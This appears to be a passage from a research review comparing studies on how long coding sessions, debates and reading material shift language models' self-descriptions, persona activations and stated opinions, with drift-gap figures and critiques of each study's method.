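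All of these studies except the unsteered conversations in *Model vs. User* examine behavior that a prompt told the model to produce. The largest study of how models describe themselves by default is Ding and colleagues' ContextEcho, first released in May 2026 and revised later that year. It draws on 57 real sessions from 29 donors who used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. Most of the sessions are software projects, and the longest has 2,484 user messages.

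The 25 probes include "Who are you?", "Are we friends?" and "What's your favorite programming language and why?" Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged each answer from 0 to 3. On the last question, a model that says it has no personal preferences gets a 3, and one that simply picks Python gets a 0. The drift gap is the average score after filler minus the average score after the real session. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, averaged 2.23 after filler and 1.40 after the session, a gap of 0.83.

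On one session of 9,643 steps, 17 of 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30 on the five questions about coding. Across all 25 questions, the gap was smaller for 22 of the 23 models. Claude Opus 4.1 had no gap, but it already stated preferences freely after filler, scoring only 0.88, so its score had less room to fall. Llama 3.3 70B scored about 2.6 in both conditions.

Ding and colleagues later tested newer models on ten sessions, including three models in September 2026:

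| Model | Tested | Drift gap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | September 2026 | 1.20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | July 2026 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | July 2026 | 0.16 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 0.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 0.01 |

Opus 4.8 hardly moved and Opus 5 moved more than any other model, so newer models aren't consistently more stable. The sessions were of the same kind, so the difference probably comes from the models' training.

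### Was it the length or the content?

ContextEcho is the best attempt so far to separate the effects of length and content, because it uses matched filler. The shift also came early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after one step of the session, and Sonnet 4.6's gap rose from 0.04 at step 5 to 0.68 at step 25. Across all 57 sessions, the gap was slightly smaller in the last third than in the first.

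The lack of change over thousands of steps is limited evidence about long contexts, because the models usually saw only about 30,000 characters at a time, however long the session had run. But when Ding and colleagues supplied the whole session, the gap still changed by only 0.01 from beginning to end (95% interval −0.17 to 0.18).

A shuffled session, or one from an unrelated project, shifted the answers about as much as the original session did. The cause therefore seems to be something that real working sessions have in common, perhaps their direct, informal style, rather than a particular history or an accumulating line of argument. Many of the 23 models were also reading a transcript that Claude had written, and may have picked up Claude's manner. In the same model, Claude Code sessions caused about twice as much drift as Codex sessions.

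Ding and colleagues report that content-free text didn't produce the shift, but two of their figures for Sonnet 5 seem to conflict with this. The gap is 0.20 when they compare the session with meaningless Latin filler and 0.68 when they compare it with "scratch", which elsewhere in the paper means no earlier context. If the two figures come from comparable samples, the filler lowered the score by about 0.48, more than the further 0.20 drop from the real content. The cause might be the filler's length or the strangeness of so much mock Latin. Thousands of spaces similarly lowered exam scores in some models. Ordinary but irrelevant prose would be a better control.

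### What the scores leave out

The small effects varied with the judge. For Sonnet 5 across all the sessions, the average gap was 0.17 when Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers and −0.12 when a GPT judge did. The negative gap would mean that coding made the answers more assistant-like. The average across five judges was 0.04, about 1% of the scale. Larger gaps were more consistent. On 250 answers from Haiku 4.5, two judges' scores gave gaps of 0.90 and 0.82. Qwen3-32B, scored by another judge, had a positive gap in all 57 sessions.

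Answers to explicit identity questions such as "Who are you?" barely changed. Their average gap across six models was 0.09, compared with 0.61 for the coding questions. A model can say that it likes Python and still identify itself as an AI. None of the 25 probes is about right and wrong, so the study mostly measures manner and stated preferences, and the models' values could have stayed the same throughout.

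The factual controls, such as 7 times 8 and the capital of France, showed no gap in 21 of 22 models. But the judge's scale measures how assistant-like an answer is, and these questions are too easy to reveal much loss of capacity. The results do show that a coding session doesn't change the manner of every answer.

After real sessions, Opus 4.1 was also 17.5 percentage points less likely to follow a request for one command with no introduction, even though its answers about itself hadn't changed.

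### Which conversations change a model's character or opinions?

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of three open models instead of asking the models about themselves. They did this while each model played up to 275 characters, such as a consultant or a ghost, and while it answered as itself. The "Assistant Axis" is the direction from the average character's activations to the default assistant's, and a model's position along it indicates how assistant-like its current state is.

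In conversations of up to 15 turns, all three models stayed close to the default when the subject was coding or writing. They moved away from it when a user talked through emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. The conversations had similar numbers of turns, so the subject must matter, but the experiment did not use neutral filler or vary length by itself.

The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous position. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message. The 53% to 77% range may be somewhat inflated, since a message from a therapy-like chat also indicates what the rest of the chat was about.

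ContextEcho measures something different, so its finding that coding shifts self-descriptions doesn't necessarily contradict this. When Ding and colleagues moved Qwen3-32B's activations back toward the assistant end of the Assistant Axis, its answers didn't become more assistant-like. A model can apparently talk about its favourite language while its activations look like an assistant's.

The most relevant study of opinions is *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked models about moral dilemmas, safety and politics, gave them a task, and then asked again. After ten rounds of debate, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its answers on dilemmas and safety, and Claude Sonnet 4 changed 24.9%. Reading long political texts changed 27.2% of Grok 4's answers on political questions and 13.5% of GPT-5's. When GPT-5 did its own web research,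 which left mostly short excerpts in its context, only 1.7% changed.

Geng and colleagues tested models after they had read 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens. Longer reading generally changed more answers with conservative books, while with progressive books answers tended to change early or not at all. Longer excerpts also contain more of a book's argument, so this doesn't separate the effect of length from that of content. Without a neutral text of equal length, it's also unclear how many answers would have changed anyway. But answers generally moved toward the politics of whatever the model had read, which length alone wouldn't cause.

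They also blanked out the sentences closest in meaning to each question. With conservative texts, Grok 4 still changed 83% to 90% of its answers on a smaller set of questions, about as many as with the full text. The overall slant of a text may therefore matter more than any single statement in it, which would fit the results from the shuffled coding sessions.

### Which predictions hold up?

Conditioning on content best explains the changes in trained-in preferences and opinions. It predicts that a short text can be enough to cause a change, as it was in the first steps of the coding sessions, and that the direction of change follows the text, as it did with political reading. It doesn't obviously explain why Latin filler might lower Sonnet 5's score.

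Values given in the prompt, by contrast, fade toward the model's default. Dilution, retrieval failure and unfamiliar context length all predict this, but unfamiliar length is an unlikely cause in dialogues of 1,800 tokens. Evidence that models can state most of the rules they break would count strongly against retrieval failure, but Zhu and Yuan's data are too inconsistent to show whether they can. Restating the rule fully restored compliance in 53% of Gemini's failures and in at least two-thirds of every other model's, but nearly every account can explain this result. Li and colleagues' intervention on attention gives dilution the most direct support, though competition from the model's own recent replies could produce much the same fading.

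These findings give little support to the load account. It predicts that a task stops doing harm once it is finished, yet in Luz de Araujo and colleagues' dialogues, the models played their characters less faithfully even though all the user's earlier requests had been answered before the test question. The account also predicts less consistent answers, while ContextEcho found something closer to a steady shift. In the released answers about a favourite language, Sonnet 4.5 never fully disclaimed a preference after the real session. The closest evidence of less consistent answers is a 2025 study by Tosato and colleagues, which, as Ding and colleagues describe it, found that conversation history made personality answers more variable in models with under 50 billion parameters.

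But none of these studies tested load properly. Nobody has asked a model the same value question with a task finished and with it unfinished while keeping the rest of the text the same. The closest comparison is in ContextEcho, where Ding and colleagues removed the sentence telling Sonnet 4.5 to set the coding task aside. If the open task were causing the drift, the model's answers should have drifted further without that sentence. Instead, the score after the real session rose slightly, from 0.66 to 0.92, and the gap stayed at about 1.1 or 1.2. But telling the model to set the task aside doesn't finish it, and no one checked whether the task was using any capacity.

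None of these studies compared a trained-in value with the same value given in a prompt over one long context, an easy task with a hard one of equal length, or work logs carrying one message with logs carrying the opposite message. None placed a long stretch of ordinary neutral prose after a value given in a prompt, or asked difficult moral questions in the middle of agentic work.
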